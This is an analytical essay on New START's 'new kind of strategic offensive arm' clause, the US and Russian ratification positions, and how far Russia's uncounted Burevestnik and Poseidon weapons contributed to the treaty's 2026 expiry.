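The forecasts were right about the dates that mattered for the treaty. Neither weapon had a confirmed deployment when New START expired, and no public evidence showed one by early December 2026. The same group of experts had predicted too late a date for Avangard, so a habit of underestimating Russia or believing its claims alone doesn't explain their forecasts. Avangard could use an existing rocket and silo, whereas Burevestnik and Poseidon needed new reactors, and Poseidon also needed new submarines.

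Hruby's "if ever" for Burevestnik now looks too pessimistic. When the review appeared, no long flight had succeeded, and the accident at Nyonoksa had just killed some of the people working on such reactors. If Gerasimov's figures are right, the basic idea works, and Russia could field a few missiles before 2030. Poseidon has a submarine at sea, and Russia's president says the weapon is nearly ready, but no long run is publicly known and its Pacific base is unfinished. A first deployment in 2027 or 2028 would fit the 2019 forecasts quite well.

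## The dispute over new kinds of strategic offensive arms

New START did not count Burevestnik or Poseidon, which fell outside its definitions, but Article V(2) let either side raise a "new kind" of strategic offensive arm with the other. In 2019 the chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee argued that the treaty limited Russia's new weapons, and Russia's ambassador denied it. In 2011, when the weapons in question were mostly American, Russia wanted the treaty to cover any new kind of weapon and the United States wanted an exception.

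### What Article V(2) did

Under the clause, a party that "believes that a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" had "the right to raise the question" in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the US-Russian body that handled the treaty's implementation. The treaty contains nothing else about new kinds of arms.

A new type of strategic offensive arm meets one of the treaty's definitions. The *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the official American commentary, describes a new kind as an offensive arm of strategic range that meets none of them. Sarmat was at most a new type, while Poseidon is a candidate for a new kind.

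An unusual weapon was not necessarily a new kind of strategic offensive arm. New START had no separate provisions for ICBMs launched from railway cars, and some American senators worried that Russia might build them. In its resolution of ratification, the U.S. Senate (2010) recorded its understanding that any such missile with a range over 5,500 km would be an ICBM and would count toward the treaty's limits. If Russia had built one, the commission would have had to work out only details such as inspections.

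Under Article V(2), a party could raise a weapon for discussion if it believed, without having to prove, that a new kind was "emerging", so it could act while the weapon was still in development. But the other side did not have to agree that the weapon was a new kind, and the weapon did not count toward the treaty's limits while the two sides talked. According to the American commentary, the country building the weapon did not have to delay deployment. The commission worked by consensus, so either side could block a decision indefinitely.

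Article V(2) did not create a new right, because either side could already put any issue on the commission's agenda. The commentary describes the clause as included "only for emphasis".

The commentary does mention one duty. If one side deployed a new non-nuclear weapon of strategic range and denied that it was a new kind, and the other side disagreed, the deploying side had to try to resolve the matter in the commission. The commentary presents this as a shared understanding, but it is not in the treaty text. It would be odd if a country had to discuss a conventional weapon on request but could refuse to discuss a nuclear one.

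### What the commission could change

Under Article XV, the commission could change the Protocol as long as the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Any other change required an amendment, which both countries had to ratify in the same way as the treaty itself.

Most of the Bilateral Consultative Commission's known work was technical. For example, it agreed in Geneva on how much flight-test data each side would hand over for a missile launch (Bilateral Consultative Commission, 2012).

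The State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) also lists the power to "resolve questions related to the applicability" of the treaty to a new kind of arm. It rules out any change to substantive rights by the commission. These statements are compatible if "resolving" meant deciding whether an existing provision already applied. The treaty already had a rule for counting reentry vehicles, so the two sides could have agreed in the commission that a glider on an ICBM is a reentry vehicle, but the treaty had no rule that could apply to a torpedo.

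Even if Russia had agreed in the commission that Poseidon was a new kind of strategic offensive arm, the weapon would not have counted toward the treaty's limits, because Article II limited only the three existing classes. Counting it would have required amending the treaty to add a new class to Article II and a new counting rule to Article III. Redefining "SLBM" in the Protocol to include torpedoes would also have required an amendment, because it would have had the same effect on Russia's rights.

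| Change | What it required |
|---|---|
| Telling the other side about a new weapon voluntarily | One side's decision, under Article VII |
| Settling technical procedures | Agreement in the commission |
| Deciding that a weapon met an existing definition | Agreement in the commission |
| Adding a new class of weapon to the limits | An amendment, ratified by both countries |

Ratifying an amendment would have been difficult in Washington. The Senate had approved New START by 71 votes to 26, only six more than the required two-thirds. The senators also wanted to keep the commission from amending the treaty without calling the change an amendment. Before the commission met to consider a proposal to settle whether the treaty applied to a new kind of arm, one of the Senate's conditions required the president to consult the leaders of the foreign relations committee, at least 15 days ahead, about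 whether the proposal amounted to an amendment.

Russia could still have agreed in the commission to show Poseidon to American inspectors or to report how many it had deployed. Either step would have given the United States information about the weapon without limiting it.

### The American exception of 2010

During the negotiations, the United States was working on conventional weapons that could hit a target almost anywhere on Earth within about an hour. The programme, called "conventional prompt global strike", included gliders like the HTV-2. Russia feared that such weapons could threaten its nuclear forces and wanted them limited.

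According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the American negotiators stated that future non-nuclear systems of strategic range would not be "new kinds of strategic offensive arms" under the treaty if they did not otherwise meet its definitions.

President Obama gave senators a similar assurance when he sent them the treaty in May 2010. In his letter, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), he wrote that the treaty did not constrain current or planned American long-range conventional strike weapons.

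The Senate then wrote the exception into its resolution of 22 December 2010 as a formal "understanding" and required the president to include it in the instrument of ratification, the document that the United States handed to Russia to bring the treaty into force. The understanding has four parts:

- Future non-nuclear systems of strategic range that fall outside the definitions are not new kinds subject to the treaty.
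- The treaty does not restrict American research or testing of such systems, including weapons "capable of boosted aerodynamic flight", meaning gliders.
- The treaty does not prohibit their deployment.
- Any agreement in the commission to limit their development or prohibit their deployment would be an amendment and would need the Senate's consent.

All four parts concern only non-nuclear weapons. The Senate did not exempt nuclear weapons that fell outside the definitions, probably because the United States had no plans to build any.

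### An early warning about the clause

Arms Control Wonk's *Two Time Bombs in New START* (2010) identified two disputes that the negotiators had put off, one over missile defence and the other over conventional missiles of intercontinental range. The post appeared three months before the vote, when the draft resolution already contained a nearly identical understanding. Joshua Pollack, who wrote it, considered the American reading of "new kinds" defensible but bad for the treaty in the long run.

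Pollack questioned whether American officials would accept that such weapons were outside the treaty if Russia deployed *nuclear* gliders. Pollack also compared arms control to squeezing a balloon, since limits on one kind of weapon can lead countries to build more of another. After the naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, navies built more heavy cruisers and aircraft carriers. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited ICBMs, which probably influenced the Soviet decision to build the SS-20, a missile of shorter range.

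The warning was good, though it was wrong about some details. Pollack expected the United States to be the country that could choose to get around the limits. Russia deployed a nuclear glider but agreed to count it. The serious dispute was about a torpedo and a cruise missile that the post did not mention.

### Russia's answer in January 2011

The Russian parliament had been expected to approve the treaty in a single day. After seeing the Senate's resolution, it switched to three readings, which it had never used for a treaty before, according to Sokov's *New START Ratification in Russia* (2011). Konstantin Kosachyov, who chaired the international affairs committee of the Duma, the lower house, said the Russian bill should counterbalance the Senate's resolution (The Moscow Times, *Duma Tackles New START*, 2011). Officials from the foreign and defence ministries helped draft the bill, so the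 law is a fair guide to what the government wanted.

Three of the law's conditions matter for the new weapons. They appear in the State Department's translation of the draft, in Arms Control Wonk's *Russian New START Resolution*, and in the final text, the State Duma's *New START Russian Ratification Law* (2011):

- Article 2(6) extends the treaty, including its counting rules, "in accordance with its terms" to any new kind of offensive arm of strategic range.
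- Article 2(7) requires the commission to settle whether the treaty applies to such an arm *before* anyone deploys it.
- Article 2(1) calls for Russia to develop and deploy new types and new kinds of strategic offensive arms that are good at overcoming missile defences.

In the American translation, the commission "should" settle the question before deployment, but the Russian word, *должен*, usually means "must". The law also has no exception for non-nuclear weapons. Sokov reads these conditions as a direct challenge to the Senate's position. They also contradicted the American position that a country could deploy a new weapon before discussing it.

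Seven years before Putin's speech, in the year when work on Burevestnik reportedly began, Russian law already called for new kinds of weapons that could get past American missile defences. The same law required Russia to settle their treaty status before deploying them.

Both houses had approved the law by 26 January, and President Medvedev signed it on 28 January, according to BASIC (2011), a British security think tank. The law took effect on 1 February, four days before the treaty (Interfax's *Law ratifying new Russia-U.S. arms pact comes into force in Russia*).

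American reactions differed. In *New START*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, called the Russian condition about the commission "totally at odds" with the American view. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, dismissed most of the Russian text as rhetoric but thought the passage on new kinds of arms might be an exception. Chernenko's *Strategic Arms Reduction Was Approved* (2011) reported from Moscow that neither government considered the two parliaments' additions legally binding, but that experts feared the additions could destroy the treaty.

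The experts had identified a real problem. Neither side could change the treaty by attaching its own interpretation, and each had rejected the other's in writing. New START therefore entered into force without an agreed meaning for "new kind".

### The two governments' positions from 2018 to 2021

After Putin's speech, the new weapons under discussion were Russian and mostly nuclear. Russia accepted that Sarmat and Avangard would count under the treaty, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov repeated this to US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo in April 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia argued that the other weapons did not meet the treaty's definitions of deployed missile launchers or heavy bombers.

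Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador in Washington, told a meeting of the Arms Control Association on 15 April 2019 that the new weapons were "not a subject matter of the treaty", according to TASS. He offered to discuss them in separate talks on strategic stability, which Russia said the United States was unwilling to resume. A month earlier, he had rejected expanding New START to count them. If the two sides negotiated a new treaty instead, Russia would want it to cover American missile defences and conventional strategic weapons too.

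Russia's argument about definitions is correct about which weapons count toward the treaty's limits, but it does not resolve the question of new kinds of arms under Article V(2). A new kind of arm is one that the existing definitions do not cover, so showing that Poseidon is not an SLBM strengthens the case for calling it a new kind.

Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, pointed out that only two sessions of the commission remained before the treaty's original expiry date in February 2021. That was very little time to settle a question the two sides had left open since 2010.

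The American position was less consistent. On 15 May 2019, Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, and David Trachtenberg, a deputy under secretary of defence, appeared before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee's chairman, James Risch, opened the hearing by listing Russia's underwater drone, its intercontinental cruise missile and air-launched cruise missiles. He then said that "these systems are limited by New START" and accused Russia of bad faith for denying it, according to the hearing transcript, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 2020).

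Risch gave no legal reasoning, and the officials did not support the claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, they testified that Russia was developing new kinds of arms that would not count under the treaty. General John Hyten, who led the US nuclear command, had told another committee in February that the two countries should expand New START to count the new weapons, which suggests that the treaty did not already count them.

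The officials treated the weapons mainly as a reason to hesitate over extending the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Talks to Begin Amid Uncertainty* reports that Thompson named them among the issues that would affect the decision. Marshall Billingslea, who became the administration's arms control envoy in 2020, sought a freeze on all nuclear warheads. This freeze would have covered the warheads on Poseidon and Burevestnik without a ruling on whether the weapons were new kinds of strategic offensive arms.

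### Did the United States formally invoke the clause?

No public document shows that the United States raised the weapons in the Bilateral Consultative Commission under Article V(2). The closest thing to evidence is Thompson's statement in May 2019 that the United States had begun discussing them with Russia at the level of technical experts. Thompson did not specify whether those discussions took place in the commission, and talks elsewhere would not have counted as using Article V(2).

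At the same hearing, Senator John Barrasso mentioned the clause directly and asked whether the treaty covered the weapons and how they would count. *Barrasso Questions Administration on Russian Weapons and Arms Control Treaties*, from his office, records the questions but not the answers. The questions show that people in Washington knew about the clause, but not that anyone had used it.

The lack of a public record proves little, because the commission's discussions were confidential unless both sides agreed to release them. The commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year, so American delegates probably had three or four chances to raise the weapons between Putin's speech and the end of 2019. Risch complained that Russia rejected "even the assertion" that the treaty limited the weapons, which might mean that American officials had asserted this privately. But Risch could equally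 have meant Antonov's public remarks a month earlier.

In late 2023, however, after Russia had suspended its participation, the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, argued that restoring the treaty would allow the United States to raise questions about new kinds of Russian arms. This is weak evidence that the question was still open, and it does not rule out an earlier attempt.

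American diplomats probably mentioned the weapons in the commission, because doing so had almost no downside. They are less likely to have formally claimed that Poseidon was a new kind of arm under Article V(2). If the administration had made such a claim, it would have had good political reasons to say so in 2019, when it was trying to show that the treaty was inadequate.

### The argument that the treaty covered the weapons

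Risch's claim needs an argument, and the best available one has four premises:

1. The weapon is an offensive arm of strategic range.
2. It meets none of the treaty's definitions of ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers.
3. An offensive arm of that range that meets none of those definitions is a new kind of strategic offensive arm.
4. New kinds of strategic offensive arms are subject to the treaty.

If all four are true, the treaty covered the weapon. Lawyers usually test such claims under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, by giving a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Russia is a party to the convention, and the United States accepts most of it as customary law without being a party.

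Poseidon and Burevestnik easily qualify as strategic in range, because Russia designed both to reach the United States from far away. Treating them as strategic also fits the treaty's purpose of making each side's long-range forces more predictable.

The treaty's existing definitions also exclude Poseidon and Burevestnik. Poseidon is not a ballistic missile, and Burevestnik is a cruise missile that no bomber carries. Russia could hardly dispute this, since it used the same point to argue that the weapons did not count under the treaty.

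It is a little less certain that Poseidon and Burevestnik are new kinds of arms. Poseidon fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase clearly enough, because no country had previously deployed a nuclear torpedo that could cross an ocean. Burevestnik is more open to argument, because the earlier American Snark was also an intercontinental ground-launched cruise missile. A Russian lawyer could therefore argue that Burevestnik is an old kind of weapon that the negotiators chose not to limit.

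That objection is clever but weak. Unlike the Snark, Burevestnik has a nuclear engine, and neither side had a nuclear-powered missile in 2010 that the negotiators could have left out. The clause was meant to let each side ask about unfamiliar weapons, which also favours a broad reading, and asking about Burevestnik would have harmed nobody.

**The claim that new kinds are subject to the treaty** is much harder to defend. Its best support is Article I, which required each side to "reduce and limit its strategic offensive arms" and seems to include Poseidon if Poseidon is such an arm. The Senate's exception also gives some support, because there was little reason to exempt non-nuclear weapons from being new kinds "subject to" the treaty unless some new kinds would be subject to it.

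But Article I required the parties to limit arms "in accordance with the provisions of this Treaty", which set limits only for the three familiar classes. Articles IV, XI and XIII also refer to "strategic offensive arms subject to this Treaty". The last four words would be unnecessary if every strategic offensive arm were automatically subject to it. Article III lists six moments at which newly built arms came under the treaty, and none of them applies to a torpedo.

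Article V(2) also suggests that the treaty did not cover new kinds of strategic offensive arms automatically. It gave each side the right to "raise the question" of a new kind. If coverage had been automatic, the text would more naturally have required the owner to declare such arms.

The treaty's purpose gives the argument some support, but not enough to establish it. The preamble expresses the hope that the treaty would increase "predictability and stability", and uncounted nuclear weapons of intercontinental range reduce both. But the preamble also describes arms reduction as a "step-by-step process", which suggests that the negotiators did not expect to limit everything at once. A treaty's purpose can help to decide between two plausible readings of a word, but it is not grounds for adding a counting rule that the negotiators never wrote.

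The argument succeeds if "subject to the treaty" is given a weaker meaning, that the treaty's consultation clause applied. The United States had a right to raise Poseidon and Burevestnik in the commission, and Russia arguably had a duty to discuss them there in good faith. If the United States had invoked the clause, Antonov's offer of talks in a different forum would not have met that duty.

The Atlantic Council (2026) similarly concludes that the new weapons did not violate New START, but says they circumvented its limits and undermined its purpose. "Circumvented" reasonably describes the effect, but none of the treaty's sixteen articles prohibited building strategic weapons outside the three counted classes.

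### The argument applied to three weapons

The same premises give slightly different results for a nuclear torpedo, a nuclear cruise missile and a conventional glider. The table uses a glider on a new rocket that has never carried an ordinary warhead, since a glider on an ICBM listed in the treaty would have counted because of its booster.

| | Nuclear torpedo (Poseidon) | Nuclear cruise missile (Burevestnik) | Conventional intercontinental glider |
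|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic range? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside the definitions? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A new kind of arm? | Yes | Very probably | Yes for Russia, no for the United States |
| Open to discussion in the commission? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counted without an amendment? | No | No | No |

Of the three, only the conventional glider gets opposite answers under the governments' positions of 2010 and 2011. The American exception has no basis in the text of Article V(2), which does not mention nuclear weapons. The rest of the treaty gives mixed evidence. A conventional reentry vehicle on an ICBM counted as a warhead, and the preamble mentions the effect of conventionally armed ICBMs and SLBMs on stability. This suggests that a non-nuclear weapon could be a strategic offensive arm. But a bomber equipped only for conventional weapons did not count, so the payload mattered for at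 least one class.

Russia's reading fit the clause's ordinary meaning better, because neither "strategic" nor "offensive" implies a nuclear warhead. The American negotiators had announced their exception in advance, but it did not become part of the treaty because Russia never accepted it.

Both sides gave this disagreement more importance than it had in practice. Even if Russia's reading was right, the United States could have deployed a conventional glider while the commission discussed it, and the glider would not have counted toward the treaty's limits until both countries ratified an amendment.

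### Whether the American position of 2010 weakened that of 2019

The United States could hold without formal contradiction that its conventional gliders were not new kinds of arms and that a Russian nuclear torpedo was one. The 2010 exception applied only to non-nuclear weapons, and Poseidon and Burevestnik are nuclear. Treating nuclear weapons differently is also sensible, since limiting them was the treaty's main purpose.

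The arguments that the United States used to protect its gliders were more of a problem, because most of them apply equally well to a torpedo. The United States had maintained that a country could deploy a disputed weapon without waiting for the commission, and that the commission could not add limits without an amendment. Russia could make both arguments about its Poseidon torpedo.

The United States would also have had difficulty appealing to the preamble's language about stability in 2019. The Senate had recorded its understanding that the preamble "does not impose a legal obligation", because it wanted to keep Russia from using the preamble against American missile defences. The United States could still have made the appeal, since a text can guide interpretation without creating a duty, but Russia would certainly have pointed to the Senate's resolution.

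The treaty's text probably weakened the American case more than the exception did. If the United States had never asked for an exception, Article V(2) would still have provided only for discussion, and Article II would still have limited only three classes of weapon. The exception mainly made it hard for the United States to seek a stronger clause, because it would have had to demand that new weapons count automatically while insisting that its own should not.

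Russia's change of position was larger. In 2011 its parliament wanted the commission to settle the status of any new kind of strategic-range weapon before deployment, with no exception for Russian ones. By 2019 its ambassador described Russia's own new weapons as outside the treaty's subject matter. Russia could reply that the deadline in its own law had not arrived, because it had not yet deployed Poseidon or Burevestnik. It could still say this when the treaty expired in February 2026, since neither weapon had a confirmed deployment by then.

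## What part the uncounted weapons played in the treaty's end

New START's end involved three events with different causes. In 2019 and 2020 the United States hesitated to extend the treaty, in 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and in 2026 the treaty expired with nothing to replace it. Russia had put neither Burevestnik nor Poseidon into service by then, which weakens the argument that new technology made the treaty obsolete and so ended it, though the treaty's definitions were old and American officials did complain about the new weapons.

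### The argument over extension, 2019 to 2021

The uncounted weapons mattered most as the treaty's original ten-year term was running out, when American officials cited them as a reason to hesitate over an extension. Another reason was that the first Trump administration also wanted limits on China, but its attempt to get them failed in 2020 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

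In the last months of 2020, the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Joe Biden agreed to a full five-year extension two weeks after taking office.

Burevestnik and Poseidon were still uncounted when the treaty was extended in February 2021, as they had been in 2019, and the extension added no limit on them. The Trump administration had thought this gap was a good reason to hold out for broader limits, but the Biden administration thought the treaty was worth keeping despite it.

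The treaty would plausibly have lapsed in 2021 if Trump had won a second consecutive term, and the uncounted weapons would have been one reason. But the freeze his administration wanted covered all nuclear warheads, including thousands on shorter-range weapons or in storage, so Burevestnik and Poseidon would still have been a small part of the dispute.

### Russia's suspension in February 2023

Putin suspended Russia's participation almost exactly a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and arms control talks included France and the United Kingdom. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and flight-test measurements, and the United States responded in kind.

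The uncounted weapons played no visible part in this decision. They were Russia's own, so Moscow had no complaint about them. If anything, their exclusion gave Russia a reason to stay in the treaty, because it limited American forces while leaving two Russian programmes unrestricted.

Inspections had stopped even earlier, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and never restarted. *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of expert interviews from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that some people already regarded the treaty as a "zombie". The suspension also closed the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the United States had the right to raise questions about new kinds of arms.

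Russia seems to have kept roughly to the treaty's central limits. In its last declaration, dated 1 September 2022, it had 1,549 counted warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department later judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

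### Why nobody could extend the treaty in 2026

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, and the two governments had used it in 2021. Press reports that Trump rejected an "extension" in 2026 were therefore imprecise, as was his own phrase "rather than extend New START". Keeping the treaty in force would have taken an amendment or a new treaty, either of which would have needed the US Senate's consent. The realistic choices were to negotiate a successor, promise informally to keep the limits, or let the limits lapse.

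On 22 September 2025, Putin offered the informal promise, under which each side would keep to the central limits for a year after expiry, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi had discussed a six-month version. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but Washington did not. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, replied "I know of no such agreement" when asked about such a deal on 17 February.

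Concern about Burevestnik and Poseidon gave the United States little reason to reject the offer, because neither accepting nor rejecting the informal promise would have limited those weapons. One could argue that refusing a partial arrangement kept up the pressure for a complete one, but if that was the plan, it had produced no negotiations by December.

China gave the United States a better reason to refuse. A limit of 1,550 warheads prevents the United States from adding more to cover the growing number of Chinese targets. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States should make a modest increase for this reason by putting more warheads on existing missiles.

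### What officials said in February 2026

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave China as the reason on 4 February, saying that true arms control was impossible without it because of its "vast and rapidly growing" stockpile (Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). But a month earlier, Trump had told the New York Times that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

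On 5 February Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated" (Sasipornkarn (2026), *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). He wanted nuclear experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". By violations he much more likely meant Russia's refusal to share data or allow inspections. He cannot sensibly have meant Burevestnik or Poseidon, since building them broke no rule in the treaty.

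Thomas DiNanno, by then the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the fullest explanation in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February. In the official text, *CD/2498*, DiNanno (2026) acknowledged that the treaty had permitted only one extension. AFP's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026) lists the reasons he gave for a new approach: "serial Russian violations", growing stockpiles around the world, and flaws in the treaty's design and implementation. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that he also called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026".

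DiNanno's two priorities for a future agreement were to take account of all Russian nuclear weapons, "both novel and existing strategic systems", and to deal with China's build-up. He also described Russia's larger number of tactical weapons as an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. The American case therefore included the uncounted weapons, but mainly as something the next treaty should cover.

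Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) described a growing consensus in Congress, shared by the administration, that a new agreement must limit both Russia's new types of weapons and China's arsenal. It quoted Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, as saying on 3 February that negotiators had written New START in "a bygone era". He could have been referring to the new weapons, to China's much smaller arsenal in 2010, or to the better relations between Washington and Moscow at the time.

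The weapons may also have had a direct effect. Russia tested Burevestnik and Poseidon within about a week of each other in October 2025. In *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial* (2026), Pavel Baev, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes Trump's order to resume nuclear testing as a response to those tests. Trump spoke of testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, so the connection is plausible but uncertain. If Baev is right, the tests soured relations at a bad time, while Putin's offer was still unanswered.

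### Zero out of 1,550

The best public numbers are the estimates that Federation of American Scientists researchers publish in the Bulletin. Their table, Kristensen and colleagues' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), lists 12 Avangards and no deployed Sarmats or Burevestniks, and gives 2028 as Burevestnik's deployment date. According to the accompanying article, Poseidon was not believed to be operational as of March 2026. An earlier edition, *Russian nuclear forces, 2024* (2024), published about a year after the suspension, lists 10 Avangards and no Sarmats.

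| | Extension, February 2021 | Suspension, February 2023 | Expiry, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burevestnik and Poseidon deployed (uncounted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the 1,550 limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Avangard deployed (counted) | At most 6 | 6 to 10 | 12 |
| Sarmat deployed (counted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding Kinzhal would raise the first row above zero, but Kinzhal lacks strategic range, and the researchers list the aircraft that carries it among non-strategic forces. Like the treaty's drafters, they evidently had trouble classifying these weapons. They also list Burevestnik as non-strategic, next to ground-launched missiles with much shorter ranges, and their table has no separate line for Poseidon.

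The gap would have grown if the treaty had lasted. Russia is thought to plan at most four submarines with six Poseidons each. With one missile on each of the nine launch pads at the probable Burevestnik base, that would make 33 weapons, or about 2% of the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. Reloads would raise the number. However, the Burevestnik base was still unfinished in March 2026, and the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, mentions "multiple failed tests of new systems".

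Other forces outside the treaty's count, or beyond what it could prevent after expiry, were far larger.

| Category | Estimated warheads, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| On Burevestnik and Poseidon | 0 |
| At Russian bomber bases, beyond one per bomber | About 140 |
| China's entire arsenal | About 600 |
| Extra warheads Russia could load on existing ICBMs and submarine missiles | 600–700 |
| Russian non-strategic weapons | About 1,800 |

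These numbers are not directly comparable, because the Chinese and non-strategic figures include weapons in storage and the extra warheads are only a possibility. Even so, nuclear torpedoes are not the largest category of weapons that New START left out.

Even for the weapons the treaty counted, the uncertainty was larger than the gap between Russia's estimated total and the limit. The Federation's researchers estimate that Russia has 892 warheads deployed on ICBMs and 704 on submarine missiles. New START counts each of Russia's roughly 60 bombers as one more warhead, which brings the total to about 1,656, roughly 100 above the limit. The researchers nevertheless think that Russia has stayed within the limits, and they warn that all their warhead numbers are uncertain. Their total includes 200 warheads on 40 Voevoda missiles, which are near the end of their service life. If half of those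 missiles were no longer in their silos, which inspectors and data exchanges could have established, the total would fall almost exactly to the limit.

New START allowed Russia to build any number of Poseidons, and an unlimited exemption makes it harder to trust the limits on other weapons. American planners also had to consider forces that would still be in service in the 2040s. These are good reasons to include such weapons in a later treaty, but weaker reasons to give up limits on 1,550 warheads in 2026, when the exempt weapons numbered zero.

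### Rival explanations

Most analysts who wrote around the time of the expiry treated the omission of the new weapons as one of several flaws in the treaty. Baev calls Burevestnik and Poseidon "definitely strategic in nature" and criticizes the treaty for omitting them, along with the Tu-22M3 bomber and Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that Russia has fired at Ukraine. But Baev considers China's absence the most important flaw from the American point of view, and blames a lack of political will for making the treaty irrelevant.

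CFR lists Russia's "exotic" delivery systems among five American priorities for new talks. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told a CFR interviewer that non-strategic warheads should come first. The Federation of American Scientists' account of the treaty's breakdown does not mention Burevestnik or Poseidon. The view that the gap in the treaty's coverage was decisive had more support in Washington, but there too, supporters mostly expressed it as a demand about the next agreement.

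The war in Ukraine best explains the suspension, since Putin made an end to American support for Ukraine a condition of Russia's return. It also helps explain why no treaty replaced New START. The two governments had begun talks on strategic stability in 2021, but the United States broke them off after the invasion. In 2023 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Moscow would not discuss arms control separately from its other disputes with Washington.

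China's build-up best explains why the United States let the limits lapse in 2026. Rubio gave it as the reason, and it fits the refusal of Putin's offer. It does not explain everything, because Washington could have kept the limits for a year while it looked for a way to include China.

The end of inspections made the treaty easier to abandon, because critics could say that limits without verification were worth little. But it was more a symptom than an independent cause, since the pandemic stopped the inspections and the conflict over Ukraine made it very hard to restart them.

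The effect of **missile defence** is harder to separate from that of the uncounted weapons, because Russia probably built them partly in response to American defences. Missile defence also made a successor treaty less likely. Trump's planned "Golden Dome", a layered missile shield with weapons in space, would add to Moscow's long-standing fear of American interceptors. American defences may therefore have caused both the new weapons and the deadlock. If so, the weapons could appear to have caused the deadlock even though they did not.

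If Russia had agreed in 2019 to count Burevestnik and Poseidon, opponents of extension would have lost one of their arguments, and the extension might have come sooner. Russia would probably still have invaded Ukraine and suspended its participation in the treaty, and China would still have been outside it. On 5 February 2026 Russia would have had no such weapons to declare. Leaving the weapons uncounted therefore probably did the treaty some damage in 2019 and 2020, none in 2023 and only a little in 2026.

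### Escaping the count or getting past interceptors?

A harsher version of the technology argument is that Russia designed the weapons to get around the treaty. If so, the gap in the treaty's definitions would be evidence of bad faith even while no deployed weapon fell into it. The rival explanation is that Russia wanted to defeat missile defences, and the unusual designs it chose for that purpose happened to fall outside the definitions.

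| | If the aim was to escape the count | If the aim was to defeat missile defences | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work | After the treaty took shape in 2009–2010 | After the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 | Russia was modifying a submarine to test Poseidon by 2007 |
| Planned numbers | Hundreds | A few dozen | 32 Poseidons |
| Avangard's rocket | A new one, outside the treaty's list | Any suitable one | A listed one, which Russia agreed to count |
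| After the treaty expired | Little reason to continue | Every reason to continue | Work on both weapons continued |

None of these rows is conclusive. The key definitions dated from 1991, so a Russian official in 2007 could already have known that a torpedo would not count. Russia has said it still observes the central limits, so an exemption from them may have some value. Governments also tend to continue expensive projects after the original reason for them has gone.

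The best evidence for the theory that Russia built these weapons to escape the treaty's limits is that it was one warhead below the limit in September 2022, which gave it a reason to want weapons that did not count. But Russia could have added uncounted weapons more cheaply by building more ordinary cruise missiles, which don't need a nuclear reactor, for its existing bombers.

Public statements are less useful as evidence of Russia's motives. Putin said in 2018 that the weapons were a response to American missile defence, and Russia's 2011 ratification law called for weapons that could overcome it, but a government with something to hide would have given the same explanation. The Bulletin attributes the weapons partly to fear of American defences, and also to national prestige and a desire for parity with the United States.

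Better evidence would come from the technical requirements that the defence ministry gave the designers, or from any legal advice it took before approving the programmes. Russia's response to a US offer of real limits on interceptors could also help. If Russia agreed to limit Burevestnik and Poseidon in return, that would support the missile-defence explanation, which would look much weaker if Russia refused. No such offer has been made public.

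On the existing evidence, Russia probably developed the weapons mainly to defeat missile defences, and prestige was almost as important. Russian officials surely noticed that the weapons would not count towards the treaty's limits, and they had no reason to mind.

### From February to December 2026

On 11 February, after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the central limits, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, according to Liang. Those limits do not apply to Burevestnik or Poseidon, so Russia could deploy both without breaking this pledge. Putin's offer was for one year, and he is due to consider in 2027 whether to continue.

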